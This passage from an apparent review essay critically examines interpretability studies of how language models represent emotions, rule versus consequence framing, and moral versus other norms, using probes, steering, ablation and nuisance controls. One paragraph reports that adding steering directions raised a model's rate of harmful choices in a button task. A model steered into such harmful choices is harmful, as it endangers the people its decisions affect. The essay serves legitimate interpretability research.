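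Keeman compared these scenes with 80 texts that name their emotions, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Probes separated the scenes from 96 neutral texts with an AUROC of at least 0.999 in every model. To check that the probes were not just detecting vivid writing, Keeman tested 24 neutral texts with as much sensory detail. The average predicted probability of emotion was 0.04 for these and 0.999 for the emotional scenes. Identifying which of the eight emotions a text conveyed was harder without emotion words. AUROC was between 0.933 and 0.989 on the scenes, compared with 0.999 or 1.000 on the texts that name their emotions.

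Keeman then trained a probe on each set and tested it on the other. The table gives the AUROC for identifying the emotion.

| Model | Trained with keywords, tested without | Trained without keywords, tested with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.943 | 0.958 |
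| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.921 | 0.956 |

Probes trained without keywords transferred better in every model. Keeman concludes that they learned a more general signal, whereas probes trained with keywords relied partly on words that the scenes lack.

Part of the difference arises because texts that name their emotions are easier to classify. A fairer comparison subtracts each transfer score from the score of a probe trained and tested on the same set. On this measure, scores fell by 0.046 to 0.124 when moving from keywords to scenes, and by 0.039 to 0.075 when moving the other way. The first drop is still larger in all six models, but by less than 0.01 in three of them. The evidence of reliance on keywords is therefore fairly strong for the two smallest models and weak for most of the others.

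Keeman also designed the scenes alone, and no independent panel confirmed that readers recognise the intended emotions. The keyword check used lists of emotion and sentiment words. Such a list would not include "urn", but a probe could learn to associate the word with grief. Using scenes about three different subjects for each emotion reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

The design would suit rules well. One set of texts would state rules with words such as "must" and "forbidden". The other would show people following rules without stating them. For example, a host glances at the row of shoes by the door, and the guest bends down to untie his laces. In the matching control, a guest would take off his shoes because they are wet. If a probe trained only on such scenes also recognised explicit rules, it could not have learned to do so from obligation words, because its training texts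 contained none. Testing an ordinary probe, trained on explicit rules, on these scenes would show how much it depends on those words.

### Equal accuracy, unequal dependence on a nuisance

The controls so far leave a practical question, which is how to choose between two probes that are equally accurate. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows that accuracy is a poor guide to what a probe measures. Let T be 1 if a text has the target property and 0 if it doesn't. Let N do the same for a nuisance, an attribute that is different from the target but may accompany it. Now compare two scores:

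s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, where 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, every text with the target scores at least 1, and every text without it scores at most α. Both scores therefore rank every text with the target above every text without it. Both have an AUROC of 1, so no test of ranking accuracy can distinguish them. But only s₂ changes when the nuisance changes and the target doesn't.

Klein uses three other measures. Leakage is how well the score predicts the nuisance among texts with the same target label:

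leakage = ½ Σₜ |AUROC(s → N, given T = t) − 0.5|

Conflict is the accuracy of the ranking where the nuisance points the wrong way:

conflict = AUROC of s for T, on texts where T ≠ N

The counterfactual measure uses pairs of texts in which an edit changes only the nuisance:

CF = (average change in s when N flips) / (average gap in s between T = 1 and T = 0)

The change counts as positive if it goes in the direction the nuisance would suggest from the training data. A CF of 0 means the edits cause no net shift, and a CF of 1 means they move the score as much as changing the target would.

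Applying the definitions to some simple scores shows why one measure isn't enough. Suppose the target and the nuisance agree in 90% of the texts and there is no noise.

| Score | AUROC for the target | Leakage | Conflict | CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T + 0.5N | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| T + 2N | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

Leakage detects the nuisance in both mixed scores but doesn't measure how much it matters. Conflict drops only when the nuisance outweighs the target. CF measures the size of the effect but requires edited texts. With real hidden states, noise makes leakage and conflict change more gradually. Klein also warns that a high conflict score doesn't establish validity, because the score −N would get a perfect 1.

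Klein tested 70 combinations of layer and method in each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The methods were the difference of means, logistic regression with various amounts of regularisation, and partial least squares, which finds directions along which activations vary with the label. In the main test, the target and the nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts. The table gives the range of CF among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

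| Target | Nuisance | CF, Qwen2.5-7B | CF, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse | The person's gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Whether a product review is negative | Use of the first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Whether a product review is negative | Use of negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

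In the biographies, one probe was more than four times as sensitive to gender as another that was just as accurate. Rewriting only what a restaurant review said about the food moved one probe's "service" score by 83% of the gap between good and bad service. In the negation setting, no probe was very sensitive. Higher accuracy did not reliably mean lower sensitivity. Among the more accurate probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and the model.

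The training data largely determined how sensitive the probes were. The first person is about equally common in positive and negative natural product reviews, while negation is twice as common in negative ones. Yet when Klein made both agree with the label 90% of the time, the typical CF was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Making the nuisance independent of the label in training removed most of the net effect in three settings, but Qwen's restaurant probes still had values of up to 0.28.

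The edits are the weakest part of the study. A language model wrote most of them, and people wrote the restaurant ones. The same model and a second one then screened all the edits. The study tested sentiment and occupation, not rules, so its figures don't measure how much a probe for rules would react to "must". But the argument about T and T + αN is purely mathematical, so it applies equally to rules.

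### Erasing the nuisance direction

A researcher can also try to remove the nuisance from the hidden states before fitting the probe. She finds the nuisance direction by comparing texts with and without the nuisance within each class, scales it to length 1, and subtracts each hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − (h · n̂) n̂

Here n̂ is the nuisance direction. After this projection, every text scores zero along n̂. In Klein's comparison for Qwen, the projection reduced the CF of a logistic probe from 0.22 to 0.07 on the biographies, from 0.17 to 0.07 for the first person, and from 0.83 to 0.34 on the restaurant reviews. The AUROC changed by less than 0.01 in each case.

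Some sensitivity remained. Projection removes only the directions that the researcher has identified, and a model may also hold the same information along other directions or in a nonlinear form. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes had more difficulty recovering the input words from middle layers, yet those same layers had the most failures due to wording in its tests. This gives some reason to think that an attribute can influence a model even when a linear probe cannot read it.

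Projection can also remove too much. If the target direction makes an angle θ with the nuisance direction, the part that survives has length

√(1 − cos²θ)

as a fraction of the original. On the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the service and food directions was between 0.65 and 0.83, so projection would leave between 76% and 56% of the service direction. In the extreme case the two coincide and nothing is left. This was the difficulty in the reasoning study, where each kind of problem came from a single benchmark.

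Overlap also explains why balanced data may not be enough. Even if the difference of means is exactly the rule's vector c, adding "must" to a text changes its score by c · u, where u is the vector that the word adds. This change is zero only if c and u are at right angles. They were in the earlier worked example, but they need not be in a real model.

### Interventions on the model

Even a perfectly controlled probe doesn't show that the model uses a direction, so researchers test this with steering and ablation. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activation (h′ = h + αv̂), and the usual control is to add a random vector of the same length. Random vectors can also have large effects. In Shi's experiment, the direction for framing changed the gap between the model's answers by 1.715 on average, while two random vectors changed it by 0.778 and 0.640.

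*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found an even smaller difference. The researchers added directions for states such as pain and sadness while a model chose which of two buttons to press. The sadness direction raised the rates of two harmful choices to 39.6% and 24.3%, while a random direction raised them to 35.6% and 26.7%. The researchers tested only one random direction, and they note that vectors of equal length don't necessarily disrupt the model equally. Still, without the random direction for comparison, they might have attributed the harmful choices to sadness.

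A direction that clearly beats random vectors may still not control what its name suggests. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector by contrasting a neutral instruction with an instruction to reason as a Kantian, who judges an act by the rule it follows. They built another in the same way for utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. Each contrast differs from the neutral instruction in two respects: it asks for an ethical framework, and it specifies which one. They therefore used each vector as the control for the other. If Y(t, v) is the score of a response for framework t under vector v, then

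specificity = Y(t, vector for t) − Y(t, vector for the competing framework)

In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every combination of method and strength in the main experiment had an average specificity below 1/12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many pairs of vectors produced identical responses. Instructions in the prompt, by contrast, separated the frameworks by 0.75 to 1 point. Xu and Sun wrote the two vectors as s + d and s − d, where s is what they share, and found that d accounted for only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. Most of each vector was s, a general request to apply some framework.

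Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones passed the test at a higher strength, so the test is not impossibly strict. The main experiment used only eight situations, though a follow-up with 24 more gave similar results. Language models scored all the responses, and the two scorers agreed only weakly on how Kantian a response was. A test for rules could compare a rule vector with one built from sentences that contain "must" but state no rule. If both vectors changed a model's verdicts equally, the effect could not be specific to rules.

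Ablation uses the projection above, with the direction for rules in place of n̂. The usual control is to remove a random direction instead.

Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to change an answer, and ablation tests whether it is necessary. A direction can pass one test and fail the other even though the model uses it. Suppose a model answers "forbidden" if either of two features is present. Adding one feature is then sufficient to produce that answer, but removing it makes no difference while the other is still there. If the model instead requires both features, removing either one changes the answer, but adding only one may have no effect.

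How necessary a component appears also depends on the test texts. Keeman disabled the attention component of one layer in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy in naming emotions fell by 52.5% on texts with keywords and by 91.7% on texts without them. Keywords may give the model another way to identify the emotion. If "must" similarly helps the model identify rules, ablating a direction on texts full of obligation words could make the direction look less important than it is.

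Neither test removes a confound, such as the word "must", that is already in the direction.

### Do the words make the rule?

All of these controls assume that a rule and its wording can vary separately, but deleting "must" from "Visitors must sign the book" may also delete the rule. Someone might object that controlling perfectly for wording would remove the rule itself, and that a probe that responds to "must" has detected part of what makes the text a rule.

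The studies above lend this objection some support. Some cues survived in Shi's rewritten questions because the wording has to show whether a question is about a rule or about consequences. In Klein's product reviews, negation helps to express opinions, although it was meant to be only a nuisance. Replacing "not good" with "bad" can make a review harsher, and two other language models judged 12–22% of the accepted negation edits to be faulty. Keeman likewise regards emotion words as part of how people construct categories of emotion.

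A text still has to express a rule in some wording, but no particular word is essential. "Shoes off inside" states a rule without using any word of obligation. "You must try the cake" contains "must" but states no rule, since a guest can decline without breaking one. A probe that only detects words of obligation would get both sentences wrong. A probe could also recognize "Shoes off inside" by its clipped style, which is typical of notices. To rule out such cues, the researcher only needs to make sure that no one wording predicts whether a text contains a rule. She can do this by writing texts with and without rules in the same forms, such as commands, notices, stories and remarks in conversation.

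She can even keep the words and change only the rule's status:

- "The club kept its rule about shoes and dropped its rule about hats. An old sign says: shoes off inside."
- "The club kept its rule about hats and dropped its rule about shoes. An old sign says: shoes off inside."

The rule on the sign is in force only in the first text. Both texts contain the same words, so a classifier based on single-word counts must give them the same score. A classifier based on pairs of adjacent words could tell them apart, but a linear classifier of this kind would fail if we added versions in which the sign is about hats. If a linear probe still succeeded on new texts like these, the model must have combined the sign with the sentence before it.

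Among the kinds of rule status, the objection is strongest for framing, because the wording of a question frames it in terms of rules. A study of framing can show at most that a direction covers many different wordings. The objection is much weaker for compliance and application, where an experimenter can keep every word of the rule and change only what the person did.

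## Do models separate questions about rules from questions about consequences?

A question about an act can cite a rule or point to the act's effects. Shi tested whether a model's hidden states separate these two framings, and whether that difference is distinct from the verdict on the act. Shi reports that both are true in three models, and that the direction for framing also influences the models' answers.

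### Four kinds of question

Shi took scenarios from three public collections of moral judgments (ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101) and added a question to each. The basic template for rule questions was "Given [applicable norm], is this action acceptable?" For consequence questions, it was "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable?" One rule question includes the social rule that you should be careful around animals you don't know. One consequence question is about an accountant who takes money from his company and hides the loss in the books.

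The collections include the correct verdicts, so each of the dataset's 1,452 examples belongs to one of four cells: rule or consequence, acceptable or unacceptable. Shi used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each from a different developer.

Shi found one direction for framing and another for the verdict. Scores along the framing direction had a correlation of 0.899 with the framing and 0.025 with the verdict. In all three models, each direction had a correlation above 0.85 with the factor it was meant to represent and below 0.06 with the other, and the correlation between the two directions was below 0.04. Shi calls this a double dissociation, meaning that each direction is strongly related to one factor and almost unrelated to the other.

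To choose a layer, Shi used the Fisher discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between the average scores of the two classes with the spread within each class:

J = (μ₊ − μ₋)² / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

In Qwen, J was highest at layer 10 (5.58) and next highest at layer 9 (4.21). It had fallen below 1 by layer 15. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(√J), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives an AUROC of about 0.99 at layer 10, 0.98 at layer 9 and less than 0.84 at layer 15.

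### A template detector would pass the same test

Each template occurs equally often with each verdict, so a direction that only detected which template a question used would have a correlation of exactly 0 with the verdict. The observed near-zero correlation is therefore not evidence against a word detector. Such a detector's correlation with framing would be 1, which is higher than the 0.899 that Shi found.

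A template, like "must" in the earlier worked example, affects a difference of means only if it is more common in one class than in the other. The balanced design uses each template equally often with both verdicts, but each template occurs with only one framing. The templates therefore don't affect the verdict direction, but they can affect the framing direction.

The templates also differ in content. A rule question usually specifies which norm to apply, whereas most of the consequence questions don't describe any outcome. The framing direction could therefore reflect whether the question supplies a standard. Shi also acknowledges that a scenario's source partly predicts its framing, because the cells are balanced across the whole dataset but not within each source.

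The double dissociation excludes the hypothesis that the model has a single scale of moral strictness, with rule questions and condemned acts both at the strict end. If it did, scores along the framing direction would have correlated with the verdict even in balanced data. But this is a modest result, because unrelated directions are nearly at right angles anyway. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the length Llama-3.1-8B uses, typically have a cosine of about 0.016. A direction for template words could easily be unrelated to a direction for the verdict.

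### Where the probe transferred and where it failed

Shi gives three reasons to think that the framing direction reflects more than wording. One is that a probe transferred to data sources left out of its training, with an accuracy of 0.967 across three of four sources. (This test treats the deontology and commonsense parts of ETHICS as separate sources.) But these three sources use very similar templates. The accountant question from Moral Stories, for example, contains the phrase "the likely effects on those involved". A probe that detected the words "effects on those involved" would transfer just as well.

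On the fourth source, the deontology part of ETHICS, accuracy was only 0.517. Each item pairs a request with an excuse. For example, one person asks whether another is supposed to bathe the dog, and the other answers that he is taking it to the groomer. Both the rule question and the consequence question begin with "Given that" and the excuse. The rule question is whether the excuse justifies "setting aside the applicable moral rule", and the consequence question is whether the circumstances make the action acceptable "despite the general prohibition".

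Shi attributes the failure to the shared opening. If so, the probe depended heavily on how a question begins, which supports the template explanation. But the failure is weaker evidence against a real distinction than it seems, because a direction that separated rules from consequences should also score about 50%. A "general prohibition" is a rule too, and neither version asks about outcomes, so such a direction should place both versions on the rule side. A better test would use questions that begin the same way but differ in whether they ask about a rule or an outcome.

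Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. They trained a separate probe on each of the five parts of ETHICS (deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality) in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes transferred unevenly between parts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe had an accuracy of 0.67 on virtue, while the commonsense probe had only 0.51 on justice. They argued that probes relying on surface cues would have transferred evenly, but this is true only of cues that all the parts share. Each part has its own format, and a probe that learned one part's format would transfer well to parts with similar formats and badly to the others.

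Xu and colleagues later ran a check that supports this objection. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones. They concluded that the probes relied partly on the wording of the benchmark's templates.

### Thirty-two questions in new words

Shi's second reason is the probe's performance on 32 newly written questions, half of them moral and half legal, which avoid the training templates.

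| Classifier | Accuracy | Correct out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword detector specified by hand | 0.750 | 24 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.594 | 19 |
| Better word-frequency classifier | 0.500 | 16 |
| Weaker word-frequency classifier | 0.438 | 14 |

Shi reports that the probe beats the strongest word-frequency classifier by 0.156, but that is its lead over the weaker one. Its lead over the better one is 0.094, or three questions. Guessing would often do as well as the probe, so the probe's score is weak evidence that it learned anything that carries over to new wording. Guessing would match the keyword detector's score of 24 only about once in 290 attempts.

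The test is also too small to show that the probe is worse than the keyword detector. The 95% confidence interval for the probe's accuracy is about 0.42 to 0.74, and their scores differ by only five questions. The detector's success shows that most of the new questions still contain words that reveal their framing, so even a perfect score from the probe would not have established that it tracked framing rather than vocabulary.

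Shi's analysis of the errors also suggests that the probe relied on vocabulary. The probe tended to fail when the rule and consequence versions opened with similar phrases. It also failed when the scenario contained explicit language about norms, which partly overrode the framing of the question. This second failure would be expected if the probe detected words such as "must" anywhere in the text, but not if it tracked only how the question was framed.

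Shi also set aside 220 items from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, but did not use them in the reported results, so a larger test would have been possible.

### How steering changed the answers

To test whether the framing direction affects answers, Shi added multiples of it to Qwen's hidden states and measured the change in the gap between the logits for the two answers. A positive change favours "acceptable". The largest dose, 60, was about 14% of the average length of a hidden state at layer 10. At a dose of 40, the direction changed the gap by more than twice as much as either of two random vectors did.

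The effect in each cell is harder to establish, because two of Shi's tables disagree. One gives results from the main steering test, which used a positive dose for rule questions and a negative dose for consequence questions. The other compares layers and uses a dose of +60 throughout.

| Question | Correct verdict | Change in main test (dose) | Change at layer 10 in layer comparison (dose) |
|---|---|---|---|
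| Rule | Acceptable | +2.025 (+60) | −1.084 (+60) |
| Rule | Unacceptable | +2.877 (+60) | −0.081 (+60) |
| Consequence | Acceptable | −0.640 (−60) | +0.916 (+60) |
| Consequence | Unacceptable | −1.377 (−60) | +1.209 (+60) |

The main test used doses of opposite sign for rule questions and consequence questions. Answers moved towards "acceptable" on the rule questions and away from it on the consequence questions. A direction that made the model more approving in general would produce the same pattern, so this result doesn't show a specific effect on framing.

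The two sets of results for consequence questions are compatible, since reversing the dose should reverse the effect. The results for rule questions conflict, because the same dose produced changes of opposite sign. The two tables therefore support different interpretations. The main test fits a general push towards approval, and Shi describes a "rule-acceptance bias" in which a positive dose raises the gap in all four cells. In the layer comparison, a positive dose does this only at layers 6 and 7. At layer 10, adding the rule direction made the model less approving on rule questions and more approving on consequence questions, which would mean the effect depends on framing.

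The layer comparison also shows that a direction's effect on answers does not reliably indicate how well it separates the framings. Shi subtracted the change for acceptable consequence questions from the change for acceptable rule questions. The result was −2.000 at layer 10 and −2.163 at layer 15, even though the framings were much harder to separate at layer 15.

Steering improved accuracy slightly, from 147 to 156 correct answers out of 240 (0.613 to 0.650). Eight of the nine additional correct answers came from consequence questions about acceptable acts, where the model had approved of only 11 of the 60 acts before steering. Making the model more approving in general would help most on these questions, so the improvement isn't evidence of better reasoning about consequences.

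Shi also compared steering with rewriting consequence questions as rule questions. The two changed the logit gap by similar amounts. This is a useful check on the size of the effect, but we would expect the same result if the direction captured only the template's wording.

Single words can also change models' answers about the deontology part of ETHICS, one of Shi's sources. When Park and colleagues added an obligation verb to its sentences, the share that GPT-4o judged to express an obligation rose from 6% to 99%. The effect depends on the model, though. Llama-3.1-8B already answered yes 98% of the time without the verb.

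### Pairs with opposite answers

The third reason comes from 20 of the 32 new questions, which form ten pairs. The two questions in a pair share a scenario but have opposite correct answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medication that a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old both need, and the 70-year-old was first on the waiting list. Both questions ask whether it is acceptable to give the 70-year-old the dose. The rule version adds that the doctor must follow the first-come-first-served rule, so the correct answer is "acceptable". The consequence version adds that treating the 10-year-old would save about 60 more years of life, so the correct answer is "unacceptable".

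A dose of +60 raised the model's score on rule questions from four to seven out of ten. It changed none of the model's answers to consequence questions, eight out of ten of which were correct, although the logit gap moved by an average of 2.61. Shi argues that a general push towards approval would have changed answers to both kinds of question in proportion.

But Shi notes that the model was already confident on the consequence questions, so the push may have been too weak to change those answers. If the other pairs resemble the medication example, a general push towards "acceptable" would correct mistakes on the rule questions and could only cause new ones on the consequence questions. That would explain the result even if the direction had no special connection to rules.

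The numbers are also very small. If three changed answers fell at random among the 20 questions, all three would be on questions of the same kind 21% of the time. Shi calls the result consistent with an effect on framing, but not a definitive statistical finding.

### Whether framing and verdict work independently

Shi also argues that the framing and verdict directions affect the model through independent processes. If so, the order in which a researcher adds them should matter little. Swapping the order changed the logit gap by 0.719 on average, compared with 0.915 for 100 pairs of random directions. Shi gives a p-value below 0.0001. However, about eight of the 100 random pairs depended on order even less, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08 and is suggestive at best.

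Another result seems hard to reconcile with independence, because the effect of the verdict direction depended on the framing. For acceptable acts, adding the verdict direction at a dose of +60 raised the logit gap by 1.113 on rule questions but lowered it by 0.410 on consequence questions.

Directions can also be geometrically distinct without having distinct effects. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (2026) examines six moral systems in 13 open-weight models. Each system had its own direction, but the directions could substitute for one another when the researchers intervened on the models. The study concerns moral systems, not the framing of questions, but its result is a reason not to infer separate functions from near-zero correlations.

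### Which control is missing

Xu and Sun object that Shi attributed the effect of steering to framing without testing a competing framing. Their main result, that Kantian and utilitarian vectors are interchangeable, does not apply directly to Shi's work, because both of their vectors included a general request to apply some framework. Shi contrasted rule questions with consequence questions, which removes whatever the two kinds of question have in common.

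Xu and Sun made a closer comparison by testing the direction that separates the two frameworks. At its natural length, this direction had about a tenth of the effect of an instruction in the prompt. A random vector as long as their framework vectors had as large an effect, because disturbances of that size lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Larger multiples of the separating direction had between a quarter and four tenths of the instruction's effect without unacceptable damage to the answers, compared with at most an eighth for random vectors. The direction therefore had some specific effect, but random vectors can also appear to favour one framework. Shi tested only two random vectors, which is too few to measure how large that apparent preference can be.

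The most useful control for Shi's experiment would be a direction made from the same wording without moral content. A researcher could contrast "Given the forecast, is this coat warm enough?" with "Considering the wind and rain, is this coat warm enough?" and check whether the resulting vector changes moral verdicts as much as the framing direction does.

The choice of outcome measure also matters. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, steered models between deontology, which judges acts by duties, and utilitarianism. To find the relevant parts of the network, they looked for weights aligned with the first token of each framework's name. One of their measures was whether the model preferred "utilitarianism" or "deontology" as the continuation of "From a". A method could succeed on this measure by changing only the name the model chose, though Yuan and colleagues also report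 supporting human evaluations. Shi avoided this problem by measuring the verdict itself. Shi's prompts also contained no option letters, which matters because Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan found that steering along their ethical directions changed whether a model preferred option A or B without making its answers more accurate.

### Shi's own conclusion

Shi describes the result as "moral reasoning style sensitivity" and does not claim that the models have internalised moral reasoning. The evidence supports this restraint. The hidden states clearly distinguish the two sets of templates, and steering shows that the framing direction can influence verdicts, which decoding alone could not show. But a direction for template words could influence verdicts in the same way, so steering does not show that the direction tracks rules.

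It is also unclear how much the models normally rely on this direction. Removing it at layer 10 had almost no selective effect on the answers. Shi suggests that the models may hold the same information elsewhere and claims only that the direction is sufficient to change answers. On prompts with neutral framing, scores along the direction did not predict whether the model reasoned in terms of rules or consequences (r = −0.056, p = 0.79). However, these figures imply a sample of only about 25 prompts, so the test could easily have missed a correlation of 0.3.

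## Do models represent moral rules apart from other norms?

Mocking a crying child breaks a moral rule, while avoiding the host at a party only breaks a rule of manners. A model might judge both acts with the same internal components, or it might have separate ones for morality. Liga and colleagues looked for moral components in 14 open-weight models, and the components they found worked much the same way for manners, prudence and other standards. Two other studies from 2026 found distinct directions for different moral concerns, such as care and loyalty.

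### Moral and conventional rules in psychology

Psychologists have asked the same question about people. In *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), Elliot Turiel distinguished moral from conventional rules by how people judge violations. People see moral violations as more serious, wrong everywhere, and wrong even if an authority permits them. Hitting a classmate is still wrong if the teacher allows it, but calling the teacher by her first name is not. Jonathan Haidt and others instead treat moral judgment as one use of a general capacity for evaluating conduct.

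Liga and colleagues take no side in this debate and use the contrast only to design their test phrases. Researchers could test Turiel's criteria directly by telling a model that an authority permits an act, then checking whether its verdict changes when the act breaks a rule of manners but not when it breaks a moral rule.

The criteria also suggest that seriousness could be a confound. If moral breaches are usually more serious than breaches of other norms, a component that responds to how serious a breach is will look like one that responds to morality.

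### Three explanations for a "moral" component

After the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may assign a higher probability to "justified" than to "wrong" as the next word. A component that affects these probabilities could respond to moral content, to whether conduct is being judged by any norm, moral or not, or only to the word "morally", and each explanation makes a different prediction.

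| What the component responds to | Prompts with "morally" | Prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | It matters more for moral phrases than for phrases about other norms | The same |
| Judgment by any norm | It matters equally for moral phrases and phrases about other norms, and less for descriptions | The same |
| The word "morally" | It matters equally for all phrases | It matters no more than a random component |

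To test these predictions, Liga and colleagues wrote minimal pairs of short phrases. In each pair, one phrase is better than the other by some standard, and the two differ in one to three tokens.

| Standard | Pairs kept | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
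| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic (quality of evidence) | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / after severe drought |

Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended categories. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators chose the intended better version, at least four saw the intended type of standard (moral, another norm, or none), and the moral rating fell within set limits. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

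Each phrase appeared in two main prompts, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". Both prompts began with two sentences such as "A flat tire on the highway is bad", because a model seldom continues a bare "is" with an evaluative word. The researchers then calculated a score from the next-word probabilities:

S = P(14 positive words) − P(14 negative words)

The positive words include "acceptable" and "good", and the negative words include "wrong" and "bad". The difference in S between the two versions of a pair measures how strongly the model favors the better version.

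### How much the heads contribute

The components under study were mainly attention heads, the units that carry out the attention step in each layer. To measure a head's effect, Liga and colleagues ran the model on the worse version of a pair, but replaced that head's output with its output on the better version. If this raised S from −0.40 to −0.35, the head's effect on the pair was 0.05. They then divided the absolute effect of each head h on a pair i by the total for all heads:

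shareᵢₕ = |eᵢₕ| / Σₖ |eᵢₖ|

Raw effects would have overstated how much of a model is devoted to morality. In an initial search on Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on descriptive ones, but the descriptive pairs also had different endings and answer words. In a pilot with moral pairs and pairs about other norms in identical prompts, the average ratio of raw effects fell from 2.25 to 1.03.

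In each model, the researchers selected the ten heads whose effects on 73 earlier moral pairs most clearly exceeded their effects on 32 descriptive pairs. They then tested these heads on the 227 new pairs. The table gives the ratio of the heads' combined shares on two kinds of pair, averaged over models. A ratio of 1 means the heads contributed equally to both.

| Comparison | With "morally" | Without it |
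|---|---|---|
| Moral / other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moral / descriptions of things | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| Other norms / descriptions of things | 1.19 | 1.21 |

The first row counts against the idea that these heads respond to moral content. Its 97.5% confidence intervals are 0.92 to 1.07 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.84 to 0.96 without it. Both fall between 0.8 and 1.25, a range the researchers had decided in advance was too close to 1 to count the heads as specific to morality. The results also rule out the idea that the heads only detect the word, because without it the ten heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads.

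Seriousness doesn't seem to explain the result either. The ratio of moral to other norms stayed between 0.86 and 1.12 in several checks, including one that compared pairs the annotators had rated equally far apart.

The ratio was 1.12, a slight preference for moral pairs, when the prompt was only the phrase and "is morally", without the two opening sentences. It was still 1.08 with "socially" in place of "morally", so most of the excess did not depend on a moral word.

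Selecting heads against descriptive pairs could have missed heads that respond only to morality. To check, the researchers chose ten new heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. These heads favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04 with the cue and 0.99 without it. Heads chosen the same way for other norms favoured those norms by ratios of 1.01 and 1.12. Choosing heads for morality therefore produced no more specialisation than choosing them for other norms.

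### What happens without these heads

To test whether the models depend on these heads, Liga and colleagues ablated all ten at once by replacing their outputs with average values. With "morally" in the prompt, the models' preference for the better version fell by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. Without the word, it fell by 18% and 21%. The heads are at least as important for prudence and manners as for morality. However, about three quarters of the preference remained, so the result does not rule out more specialised components elsewhere.

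The heads mattered even more on text written by others. The researchers tested the heads on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, one of the collections that Shi used, half acceptable and half unacceptable. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between the two classes by a median of 37–39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads. But the test contains no separate set of scenarios about other norms, so it can't show whether the heads process moral and other norms in the same way.

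The effect was less consistent when models didn't have to answer with an evaluative word. In one test, the model chose between the two versions by answering with a letter, A or B. Ablating the ten heads weakened the preference by a median of 24% on moral pairs and 21% on other pairs, while ablating random heads weakened it by 5% and 7%. But ablating the ten heads had a larger effect than ablating any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models on moral pairs and seven on other pairs. In some models, then, the heads may matter mainly for putting an evaluation into words.

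### The heads also respond to good and bad luck

The ratios in the table show that the heads contributed about a fifth more to pairs about other norms than to descriptions, which seems to support the idea that they evaluate conduct by any norm. But the difference could come from the presence of a person instead of a norm, because the normative pairs were about people and all 40 descriptions were about things, such as harvests and strawberries.

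Liga and colleagues therefore wrote descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is being judged. One pair contrasts winning the raffle at a village fair with losing it. Language models, rather than the human annotators, checked these pairs and kept 58.

| Comparison | With "morally" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Other norms / good or bad luck for a person | 1.11 | 1.00 |
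| Good or bad luck for a person / descriptions of things | 1.08 | 1.22 |

Without the cue, the heads contributed just as much to the raffle pairs as to the pairs about norms. Whether the phrase was about a person explained the whole difference between the norm pairs and descriptions of things. With the cue, the heads' contributions to the norm and raffle pairs did differ, but this is harder to interpret because "Winning the raffle is morally" is an odd start to a sentence.

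Losing a raffle is bad but breaks no rule, so the most natural interpretation is that these heads help the model distinguish good from bad, with breaches of norms among the bad things. Their share was four times that of random heads even for descriptions of things. There is good evidence that moral and other norms share components, but it isn't evidence that those components represent norms.

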